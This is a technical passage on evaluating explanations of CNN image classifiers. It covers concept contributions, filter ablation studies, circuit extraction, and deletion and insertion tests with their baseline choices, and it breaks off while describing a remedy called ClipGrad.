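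Calculating contributions also requires a baseline. Vanian and colleagues use artificial activations that put every concept detector exactly at its threshold, where the concept is neither present nor absent, instead of using zero. They subtract the logit at this baseline from the image's logit, then split the difference into one contribution per concept and a residual that no concept explains.

They named each concept based on the images that activated it most, its overlap with facial regions and its effect on the two classes. Some concepts overlap little with the regions they are named after. The concept they call "fake-eyes" had an IoU of only 0.01 with each eye and 0.03 with each eyebrow, while "real-nose" had an IoU of 0.19 with the nose. Small eyes and coarse detection maps lower these figures, but the name "fake-eyes" would not have passed Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04.

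The study also includes a case of sensitivity without contribution. One of the 16 concepts had a sensitivity of 0.98 for the class "real", among the highest, on a score related to TCAV's. But its detector found it in none of the images, real or fake. Moving the activations in the concept's direction would make the network more likely to classify a face as real, but judging by the detector, the concept played no part in any of the network's decisions.

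To test faithfulness, Vanian and colleagues took pairs of images and replaced the first image's concept amounts with the second's, leaving the rest of its activations unchanged. The network's prediction then matched its prediction for the second image in 87.34% of cases. About 78% of the test images are fake, so if the pairs were random and the network mostly right, the two predictions would agree about 66% of the time without any change. The concepts therefore carry much, but not all, of the information behind the decision. The result may be slightly optimistic because the researchers also considered this accuracy when they chose to use 16 concepts.

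In a second test, the researchers added or removed selected concepts in images that the network had misclassified, which corrected 99.8% of the predictions. This shows that the directions can control the output. It is weaker evidence about why the network made the original mistakes, because they chose the concepts to which the output was most sensitive and adjusted them to favor the right answer. A large enough change along a sensitive direction can flip a prediction even if that direction did not cause the error.

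## Switching filters off or turning them up

Researchers can test a filter by changing its output instead of calculating its contribution. In an ablation, they set the filter's activations to zero, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the new score or accuracy with the old one. When several layers follow the filter, the fall in the score can differ greatly from the calculated contribution, often because of redundancy.

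Suppose a cat score is max(a, b), where a = 5 is the activation of a head filter and b = 4.8 is that of an ear filter. The gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b, so gradient times activation assigns all 5 points to the head filter. But switching off the head filter alone lowers the score by only 0.2, to the ear filter's 4.8. Switching off the ear filter alone doesn't change the score, and switching off both lowers it by 5.

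All of these figures are correct. The head filter's activation produced the 5 points, but the score would have been only slightly lower without it. "This is a cat because of the head" is therefore true only as a statement about which activation produced the score, not about how much the score depended on that filter. Ablation can also overstate a filter's contribution. If the score were min(a, b), or 4.8, switching off either filter would remove all 4.8 points, so the two losses would add up to twice the score.

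### Do filters that favour one class matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to question the common focus on filters with an obvious speciality. They measured each filter's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the filter's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A filter that averages 4 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 3/5, or 0.6. The score is 0 for a filter that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a filter that responds to only one.

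The researchers then switched off one unit at a time and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so switching off more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, selective filters were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying networks through their highly selective units may be misleading.

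However, class selectivity is different from semantic clarity. A filter that reliably detects heads, whether of cats, dogs or horses, has low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their result is little evidence of whether a head filter matters.

They also measured the loss of accuracy across all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that this hides how single filters affect particular classes. They switched off a filter that responded to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

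For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for the class "waterfall" after a waterfall filter was removed. Each class had only 200 test images, so the largest of 365 changes will be big partly by chance. As a check, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer into random mixtures of filters and removed those one at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than they did with real filters, so chance can't account for the whole effect.

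The two studies' correlations are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that switching off less selective filters reduced overall accuracy more, while switching off more selective ones reduced accuracy more on the worst-hit class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar pattern, in which some units matter to most classes, some to a few, and some to none.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a filter's label predicts its use. They fitted a simple classifier to the filters' Network Dissection overlap scores in three trained AlexNets, to predict which class would be hurt most by removing each filter. On filters from two other AlexNets, it was right 38.7% of the time, far better than guessing among 365 classes. This is direct evidence of a link between what a filter detects and what the network uses it for. But the classifier was wrong for about six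 filters in ten, so a label can't replace the ablation.

### Removing small groups

Zhou and colleagues removed filters cumulatively, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Averaged over the classes, removing five filters this way lowered accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random filters made almost no difference.

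Bau and colleagues did a similar experiment on the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. For each type of scene, they ranked the filters by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell that scene from all others. They used training images for the ranking and separate images to measure the effect of removing groups of filters, so the results don't just reflect filters that happened to matter for the test images. The table shows the results for "ski resort".

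| Filters removed | "Ski resort" against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same held for the other scenes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important filters lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Twenty filters, or 4% of the layer, were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for recognising a type of scene. If many of the 492 had looked unimportant only because they duplicated one another, removing them all together should have lowered accuracy more. Some of them may still have duplicated filters among the 20.

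The four most important filters for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which is a very plausible explanation. The ablation shows that the network relies on those filters, but not that it relies on snow. If the snow filter also responds to white walls or clouds, removing it deletes information about them too. The accuracies are also averages over many photographs, and the network may recognise one ski resort from the trees and another from the houses. To explain the decision on a single photograph, a researcher would have to switch off the filters for that photograph.

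Bau and colleagues found that filters important to many classes matched named concepts better than filters important to one class or none. This is encouraging for filter-based explanations, because the filters that are easiest to describe tend to be ones the network uses widely.

### Training networks to do without selective filters

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised a different objection in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Ablation removes a filter from a network that learned its other weights with that filter in place, so it can't show whether the network had to learn a selective filter to begin with. Redundancy can also hide the importance of a property that many filters share. As an example, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, who found no benefit from selectivity when they removed units one at a time but a mild benefit when they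 removed several together.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average class selectivity).

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Twenty networks were trained for each setting. With α = 0, a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Accuracy stayed above its original level until selectivity fell to 0.12. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity even slightly reduced accuracy, and with α = 5 the accuracy of the ResNet-18 dropped to about 25%.

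A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of filters, much as a rotation does. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of filters with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. The other layers had therefore not merely moved their selectivity into combinations. Filter-based explanations usually describe the last two layers, where class information remained available in combinations even when individual filters had lost it.

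These results show that a CNN can classify well without class-selective filters, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has. A network trained under the penalty might recognise bedrooms without any bed filter, while removing the bed filter from Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet still lowers performance on "bedroom" by 15 points. An explanation of how one network recognises bedrooms therefore doesn't establish that every network must do it that way. The role of selectivity may also change during training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found it important for learning during the first passes through the training data.

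### Turning filters up

The opposite of switching a filter off is to amplify it and see whether the network changes its answer. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present "Manifestation Units", structured records of what each part of a network responds to, which users can search in ordinary language. They tested the records on a small CNN with 224 filters, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

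One experiment tested whether amplifying eight filters associated with a target class would make the network assign that class to an image of a different one. The filters' activations were multiplied by 30, 50 or 70 for each of the 90 pairs of starting and target classes, giving 270 trials. A trial succeeded if the network switched to the target class and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. The success rate was 76.3%, compared with 6.7% for eight random filters.

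The choice of filters mattered. Chouman and colleagues retrieved only filters that responded more to the target class than to any other. When they instead picked filters by selectivity, without this rule, the success rate was 58.9%. They had seen the reason early on, when trying to change the prediction for a dog image to "cat" sometimes made the network more confident in "dog". One filter scored 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, so turning it up to produce "cat" mainly strengthened "dog".

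Multiplying a filter's activation by 30 to 70 can change the network's prediction without showing how much the filter matters in normal operation. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a dog logit of 9 and a cat logit of 6. A cat filter has an activation of 0.2 on this photograph and a weight of 1 for "cat", so it contributes 0.2 points. Multiplying its activation by 50 gives 10, which raises the cat logit to 15.8 and changes the prediction to "cat". This shows that the filter pushes towards "cat", which its weight already implied. The prediction would change even if the filter never contributed more than half a point on any real photograph of a cat. An activation of 10 may also be far above anything the filter produces in use, in which case the later layers were not trained to handle it.

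The success rates fit this concern, rising from 44% at a factor of 10 to 73.3% at 30, 75.6% at 50 and 80.0% at 70. The system's default for interactive use is 1.5, well below the lowest factor in the evaluation. The results with random filters do rule out the possibility that any large enough disturbance will produce the chosen class. The experiment is therefore evidence of how the filters can affect the output, but much weaker evidence of how they affected it in an ordinary decision.

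Multiplication also cannot turn up a filter whose activation is zero, so the method can use only target filters that already respond a little to the starting image.

The study's ablation test is better evidence about normal operation, because filters followed by a ReLU often output zero on ordinary images. Chouman and colleagues took images that the network had classified correctly (the paper gives both 100 and 1,000 as the number per class) and switched off the eight filters retrieved for the correct class. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61.7%, while switching off eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points. The difference between the two drops was 11.2 points with three filters, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. For deer, the difference with eight filters was only 4.7 points.

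Chouman and colleagues conclude that the retrieved filters causally mediate the network's classifications. The ablation supports this for the classes as a whole, except perhaps deer. But more than six in ten decisions stayed the same when all eight filters were switched off. It would be wrong to claim that the network needed these filters to classify those images, although they could still have supplied much of the score.

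### Keeping only the circuit

A circuit is a set of filters and the connections between them that are supposed to produce a particular decision. A circuit for "crocodile" might connect filters for scales, teeth and long snouts across several layers. Circuit studies take the test in which Bau and colleagues kept 20 filters in one layer and extend it to the whole network.

One way to propose a circuit is to trace the strongest activity through the network. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) first finds a small part of the image that preserves the decision, then passes only that part through the network. It keeps the most active filters in each layer. It scores each connection by multiplying the size of its weights by the activity of the filter it comes from, and also uses gradients to trace influence backwards. For a photograph of an Entlebucher mountain dog, about 5% of the pixels preserved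 the decision, and the network's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53.

That result concerns the pixels, but Suhail and colleagues also describe the graph of filters as sufficient for the prediction. Strong activity alone can't establish this. Their connection score uses the absolute size of the weights, so a connection that lowers the next filter's activation can rank as high as one that raises it. The direct test is to switch off every filter outside the graph and see whether the network still makes the same decision.

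Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run that test and address a further problem, which is that the circuit can depend on the images used to find it. A researcher typically collects images of a class, scores every filter on them and keeps the top fraction. Swapping a few photographs of crocodiles for others may then produce a different circuit, although the network hasn't changed. Their method checks each filter's place in the circuit:

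1. It deletes each image from the collection with a probability of 0.6.
2. It finds a circuit from the images that remain, and repeats both steps 1,000 times.
3. It keeps a filter only if the results show, with 99.9% confidence, that the filter's chance of selection is above 0.95. It rejects filters that are reliably left out and abstains on the rest, which it also leaves out of the circuit.

The result comes with a mathematical guarantee. If p is the probability of deleting an image and τ is the required chance of selection, the filters that passed or failed would keep their status after any r changes to the collection, where

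r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so r = 1. By default, then, the guarantee for image classifiers covers adding, removing or replacing a single image. Other settings give larger guarantees, but they require deleting more images, which can make it harder to find a good circuit in a small collection.

Anani and colleagues tested two CNNs, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, with circuits for 100 ImageNet classes. In ResNet-101, the best certified circuits kept 34% of the filters and were 95% accurate on images of their own class. The best ordinary circuits kept 70% and were 83% accurate. (The paper's largest reduction in circuit size, 80%, was in the language model GPT-2.) When the researchers searched for circuits again using other image collections, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals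 than the ordinary ones did. The exception was ImageNet-O, where both kinds varied a great deal.

The accuracy figures need care, because the whole network was only 78% accurate on the same ImageNet classes. The gap was much wider on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, where the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the whole network was 7% accurate. A circuit that correctly classifies photographs the network gets wrong can't accurately explain the network's decisions on them. Accuracy was also measured only on images of the circuit's own class, so a stripped-down network that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% for crocodiles. Bau and colleagues' measure would have detected this, because it also counts errors on other scenes.

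Anani and colleagues attribute the gains to removing competing and spurious features. For "digital watch", the certified filters responded to watch faces and dials, while the filters on which the method abstained mostly responded to features such as hands and wrists. If the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful explanation has to include them, even though the certified circuit looks like a better definition of a watch. The guarantee means that the method would select the same filters if it were given a slightly different collection, but a stable method can still leave out something the network uses.

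### What to put in a filter's place

Most of these studies replace a filter's activations with zero. Another option is to replace them with the filter's average activation, and the choice can change the answer, as it can with the baseline for calculated contributions. Suppose a filter adds 3 points to the cat score on nearly every photograph. Replacing its activations with zero usually lowers the score by 3 points, while using the average leaves it unchanged. On a rare photograph where the filter doesn't activate, using zero changes nothing and using the average adds 3 points. Zero represents a filter that detects nothing, while the average represents one that provides no information about this particular photograph.

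Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods by removing more and more filters from CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing each activation with its average at that position did significantly more damage than replacing it with zero. A possible explanation is that the average, though it may seem more neutral, can be a value the filter never produces. If a filter outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the others, its average is 1, but its usual output is 0. For a filter that is almost always active, zero could be the more unusual value.

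Removing many filters at once makes it harder to tell why accuracy fell. When Bau and colleagues removed 492 of 512 filters, the later layers received activations unlike any in training, so a fall in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar input as well as from the lost information. A small fall is more convincing, because the network still performed well despite the unfamiliar input.

Removing an equal number of random filters helps separate the two causes, but the random filters may have smaller weights than the selected ones. Zhou and colleagues found that removing filters with larger weights caused a greater drop in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-hit class. A stricter control would match the random filters to the selected ones in both number and weight size.

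### One at a time or together

Redundancy also depends on how a network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of that layer's filters at each training step. After training, removing any single filter did far less damage to individual classes, and Network Dissection matched far fewer filters to nameable concepts. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying the same information into several units. In such a network, a filter that seems unimportant when removed alone may have a duplicate.

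Testing filters jointly can reveal this, but a layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs and far too many larger groups to test them all. Zhou and colleagues used a search that takes much less computation. At each step, it removes the filter whose loss does the most damage. It can still miss exact duplicates, because removing any one of them does no damage and so gives the search no basis for removing it first.

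A compromise, which is the principle behind SHAP, is to average a filter's effect over all the orders in which the filters could be removed. In the example with activations of 5 and 4.8, removing the head filter lowers the score by 0.2 if it is removed first and by 5 if it is removed second, an average of 2.6. Removing the ear filter lowers the score by 0 if it is removed first and by 4.8 if it is removed second, an average of 2.4. The two averages add up to the full score of 5 and show that both filters could support the decision. For a whole layer, researchers can only estimate these averages from a sample of orders, and most of the sampled removals will produce combinations of activations that never occur when the network is in use.

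## Removing the highlighted parts of the image

Switching off a filter shows whether a network depends on that filter, but many explanations are heatmaps, which rank regions of the image by their importance to the decision. Researchers can test this ranking without looking inside the network. They remove the highest-ranked regions and measure how far the class score falls, or they keep only those regions and measure how much of the score remains.

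### Deletion and insertion

An early version of the test, pixel flipping, replaces small patches of an image with random values in the order given by a heatmap. *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2017) used it to compare heatmap methods, rating a heatmap higher the faster the class score fell. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) paired a deletion test with an insertion test, which adds pixels instead of removing them. These two tests are now the most popular way to score heatmaps.

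The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank all the pixels by their value in the heatmap.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with those of a baseline image, which may be black, a single average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Run the network and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Repeat with more pixels until none of the original photograph is left, then calculate the area under the curve of probabilities.

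Insertion starts from the baseline image and restores the original pixels, again from highest-ranked to lowest. The table gives invented curves for a photograph of a cat.

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, heatmap order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.245 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
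| Insertion, heatmap order | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.695 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.475 |

The area is the step width times the sum of the probabilities, with the first and last halved. For the first row, this is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025) = 0.245. A good heatmap has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. The areas also depend on the network and the photographs, so they mean little without a comparison, such as the areas for a random order.

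The two random rows have the same area because one curve is the other in reverse, as long as both tests use the same baseline image. Deleting a random 40% of the pixels leaves the other 60% at random positions, and inserting a random 60% gives the network the same kind of input.

Deletion roughly tests whether the highlighted region is necessary, and insertion roughly tests whether it is sufficient, over a range of region sizes. If either a cat's head or its striped flank is enough on its own to produce the label, a heatmap that ranks the head first will do well on insertion and badly on deletion.

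### When the two tests disagree

The deletion and insertion tests can agree on which heatmaps are more faithful. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small CNN to recognise the hand signs of the Bangla alphabet and tested its heatmaps on 200 photographs. Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.081, against 0.211 for a random order, and an insertion area of 0.888, against 0.605. Grad-CAM++, a variant that produces sharper maps, came between Grad-CAM and the random order on both tests. Its maps fitted tightly around the fingers, but the network also used the rest of the hand, so they were less faithful than Grad-CAM's.

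In a similar study of diseased plants, the insertion and deletion tests gave conflicting results. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a CNN that diagnosed diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs with 99.52% accuracy. They tested the same two heatmap methods, again on 200 images. The heatmaps scored slightly better than a random order on insertion (0.932 and 0.925, against 0.902) but clearly worse on deletion (0.356 and 0.340, against 0.225).

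Mandal and Syfullah's team attributes this to the leaf, which fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over. Removing one compact region leaves enough diseased tissue elsewhere for the network to make its diagnosis. The team concludes that insertion, the test its heatmaps passed, is more informative for such images.

Their explanation accounts for the score falling slowly when the highlighted region is removed. It accounts less well for the success of random deletion, which may be partly due to how the test damages the image. Random deletion scatters small changes over the whole leaf, while deletion in heatmap order leaves large areas untouched. A fairer control would remove a compact region of the same size and shape from elsewhere on the leaf.

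The areas for the random order are also odd, at 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion. They should be about equal if both tests used the same baseline image. The hand-sign study has a similar gap. Both papers describe a blurred baseline, but these figures suggest that the fill, or some other detail, differed between the two tests. If deletion set pixels to zero, as RISE did, then random deletion covered the leaf in specks of a single colour. In a separate experiment by Mandal and colleagues, noise at the third of five strengths cut their network's accuracy to 67.33%, while blur left it above 90% even at the fourth. The random order may therefore have scored better than the heatmaps on deletion because it disrupted the network, not because it found the evidence any better.

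If the deletion result is sound, the highlighted part of the leaf was enough for the diagnosis but not needed for it.

### Images unlike anything in training

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike any image the network was trained on. When the score falls, we can't tell from this test whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar appearance of the image.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how far the altered images are from the training data. They compared the network's internal response to each altered image with its most similar response to a training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it, because deletion starts from an intact photograph and most of the area under the curve builds up before much of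 the photograph has been removed. Picard and colleagues argue that because insertion starts from an image that is all baseline, it favours heatmaps that make the image look normal again in as few steps as possible, which isn't the same as finding the evidence for the decision.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a solution to this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has been trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy can't be explained by the images being unfamiliar. The missing pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image could not replace. Many popular heatmap methods did no better than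 a random ranking. Only certain methods that combine the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image, such as VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did better.

This is a serious result, but ROAR tests a retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original. For the face classifier that used the eyes to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, a faithful heatmap would highlight the eyes. ROAR would then remove the eyes from every photograph and train a new network, which could learn to use the mouth and be just as accurate. ROAR would therefore rate the eyes as unimportant and give the heatmap a low score, even though the original network relied on them.

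The shape of the deleted region can also mislead. If a heatmap method removes a wing-shaped patch from every bird, the new network can learn that a wing-shaped hole means "bird", so accuracy stays high even though the wing is gone. Text classifiers and class-specific filters had the same weakness, because the choice of what to keep could reveal the answer. ROAR is therefore better for finding which pixels carry information about the class than for finding which ones a particular network used.

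### The choice of baseline image

If the network isn't retrained, the result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 heatmap methods and over 2,000 photographs. They tried 11 replacements, or baselines, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much between baselines that a researcher could favour a method by choosing a baseline that suited it. The insertion ranking was more stable, but the insertion test depends on strange images, so that stability is less reassuring.

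The problem arises even in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Replacing pixel i, with value x_i and weight w_i, by a baseline value r_i lowers the score by

w_i (x_i − r_i).

The correct ranking of pixels depends on the baseline value, r, that replaces them. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.6 and a weight of 10, and another has a value of 1 and a weight of 5. Replacing them with black (r = 0) lowers the score by 6 and 5 respectively, so the first pixel should rank higher. Replacing them with grey (r = 0.5) lowers it by 1 and 2.5, so the second should rank higher.

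Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models with a black baseline, gradient times input and three other methods, including RISE, get the best deletion scores. When the baseline adds random noise to a pixel instead, the best scores for the same model go to saliency, which uses the gradient alone, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Ju and colleagues found the same kind of bias toward particular methods in tests on text classifiers.

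Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on maps showing which chips on a silicon wafer failed. Two were CNNs and two were transformers, which are built around attention. The heatmaps for ViT-Tiny, one of the transformers, came from its attention weights, and those for the other three networks came from Grad-CAM. The table shows deletion areas for 198 wafer maps, where lower is better.

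| Network | Zero baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny fell from a clear first place to third. Jia and colleagues defend the zero baseline for wafers because zero is the value of the empty background, so setting a failed chip to zero erases it completely. Blurring mixes in the neighbouring chips, and if those have failed too, the defect may remain visible. This argument is good for wafers but doesn't apply to photographs, where black is just another colour.

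The ResNet did best under blur, which casts doubt on the test, because its heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Deletion areas are also hard to compare across networks, since a network whose class score drops easily when pixels are replaced with the baseline will get a low area from almost any heatmap.

RISE, the source of the two tests, is also a heatmap method. It covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. This closely resembles deletion, and on the wafer maps RISE did far better than the other heatmaps, with areas of 0.091 to 0.130. Despite this resemblance, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on photographs of industrial products, on all three networks that Jia and colleagues tested with both methods.

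The baseline doesn't always change which method scores best. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compared three methods on one network using noise, zero and blur as baselines, and the methods ranked in the same order with each. However, the best method's lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with zero to 0.063 with blur. Rankings are also less likely to reverse among three methods with large gaps between them than among 15.

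### Looking for a better baseline

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information without making the image strange to the network. None of the baselines they tested did both well, and those that removed more information generally produced stranger images. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted a class even when the baseline replaced the whole image.

Using a generative model to fill each gap with something realistic works only if the network ignores the background, which is one of the things the test is supposed to find out. Picard and colleagues object to this method with the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If deletion removes the snow, the generative model paints in more snow based on the surroundings. If deletion removes the dog, the model may paint snow there too.

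The paper proposes a new baseline, created separately for each network. The method adjusts an image until the activations entering the network's final layer are as close to zero as possible, so the logits come almost entirely from that layer's constant terms. To keep the image fairly natural, the method fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the average for real photographs and changes only its phase. This baseline removed information more efficiently than the others and stayed closer to the training images.

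This baseline is an improvement, but the program may not find the best possible image. A photograph with patches of the baseline is still a collage, even if the baseline alone looks empty to the network. And because each network has its own baseline, different networks no longer get quite the same test.

### Heatmaps made to score well

If the two areas measure faithfulness, optimising them directly should produce a faithful heatmap. Møller and colleagues do this with a second network, Ra-NEM, which learns to rank the pixels of any image. In each training step, they keep a random number of its top-ranked pixels, replace the rest and reward Ra-NEM if the original network still predicts the same class. They define faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 across four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE, but it came fifth on VGG-16.

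Møller and colleagues state that direct optimisation is a principled approach if one accepts this definition of faithfulness. They also checked that the heatmaps were stable under noise and changed when the network's weights were randomised. None of these checks identifies which filters the prediction depended on when the network was given only part of an image.

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) built a method called Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) to maximize the insertion score, then examined the network's filters during the insertion test.

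For each image, EQO learns five masks that replace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of it. A mask gives each pixel p a value α_p between 0 (baseline) and 1 (original), and EQO adjusts these values to reduce

loss = −(class logit of the masked image) + β |Σ_p α_p − (1 − q)N|,

where q is the share to replace, N is the number of pixels and β sets the strength of the second term. The first term rewards a high class score and the second keeps the mask to the right size. Each smaller kept region must lie inside the next larger one, so the average of the five masks gives a single ranking of the pixels.

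On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO had the best insertion areas of all the methods but the worst deletion areas. Its insertion area was 0.729 for VGG-16 and 0.849 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best existing methods. The insertion areas alone would usually be taken to mean that EQO's heatmaps were by far the most faithful. The heatmaps looked like scattered noise, though an implausible heatmap can still be faithful.

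### The same label through other filters

To find out whether the high score came from the original computation, Zhang and McMillan combined insertion with filter ablation. They start with the intact photograph and switch off filters in the last convolutional block one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the class probability most. They stop when the probability has fallen to half its original value. The filters they have switched off are the ones that supported the original prediction. They then repeat the insertion test with these filters still off and calculate

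ρ = (insertion area with the filters off) / (ordinary insertion area).

ρ is 0.4 if a heatmap's insertion area falls from 0.50 to 0.20, and 0.8 if it falls from 0.75 to 0.60. In the second case, most of the score did not depend on those filters.

| Heatmap | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, ρ | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
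| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |

With the filters off, EQO's partial images kept 79% of their score on VGG-16 and 82% on ResNet-50. The intact photograph keeps at most half its class probability with the same filters off, because the search stops once the probability falls that far. Partial images from Grad-CAM and RISE kept a little less than half their score, roughly as expected if they used the same filters as the whole photograph. EQO's partial images depended on those filters less than the photograph did. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, meaning that the network reaches the same label through features that did not originally produce it.

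Switching off the same number of random filters in VGG-16 barely changed the scores for any method, so the number of filters removed doesn't explain the result. EQO's ρ also stayed far above that of the other methods in two earlier layers of VGG-16 and when the search stopped at 25% or 75% of the original probability. It was between 0.73 and 0.92 in these tests.

However, a high ρ doesn't prove that the original filters stopped contributing. The areas use probabilities, which hardly change once one class is far ahead. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2 points on the original photograph, and the chosen filters supply 3 points of that lead. Without them, cat trails by 1, and with only these two classes its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.27. If EQO's partial image gives cat a lead of 12 points, of which the same filters supply 6, removing them still leaves a probability above 0.99. The chosen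 filters contribute more on the partial image than on the original photograph, but the other filters can now produce the label without them.

A second test starts from an entirely black image. Zhang and McMillan used EQO to make the network predict each of the 999 ImageNet classes other than the one it already predicted for black. On five CNNs, EQO succeeded for 92.8% to 100% of these classes, even though the image contained nothing to explain. This is possible because the baseline is not black (its values are zero only after the usual rescaling of pixel values), so mixing the two images through a mask can create a pattern. A high insertion score may also come partly from patterns in the mask.

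They also compared the network's activations on partial images with those on the original photograph. For VGG-16, the average squared difference was 3.62 with EQO and 0.57 with Grad-CAM++. The results are less clear on a second measure, which compares the pattern of activations regardless of their strength. By that measure, an older method, integrated gradients, differed from the original even more than EQO did. But its insertion score was very low, so its partial images did not restore the prediction. A large difference from the original activations therefore suggests rerouting only when the prediction also returns.

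### Keeping the optimisation on the original path

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, restricts how EQO updates its masks. At every step, it compares each activation on the partial image with the same activation on the original photograph and blocks any part of the update that would move the two further apart. If an activation was 3 on the original and is 5 on the partial image, ClipGrad blocks a change towards 6 but allows one towards 4. The network's weights stay the same. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original photograph.

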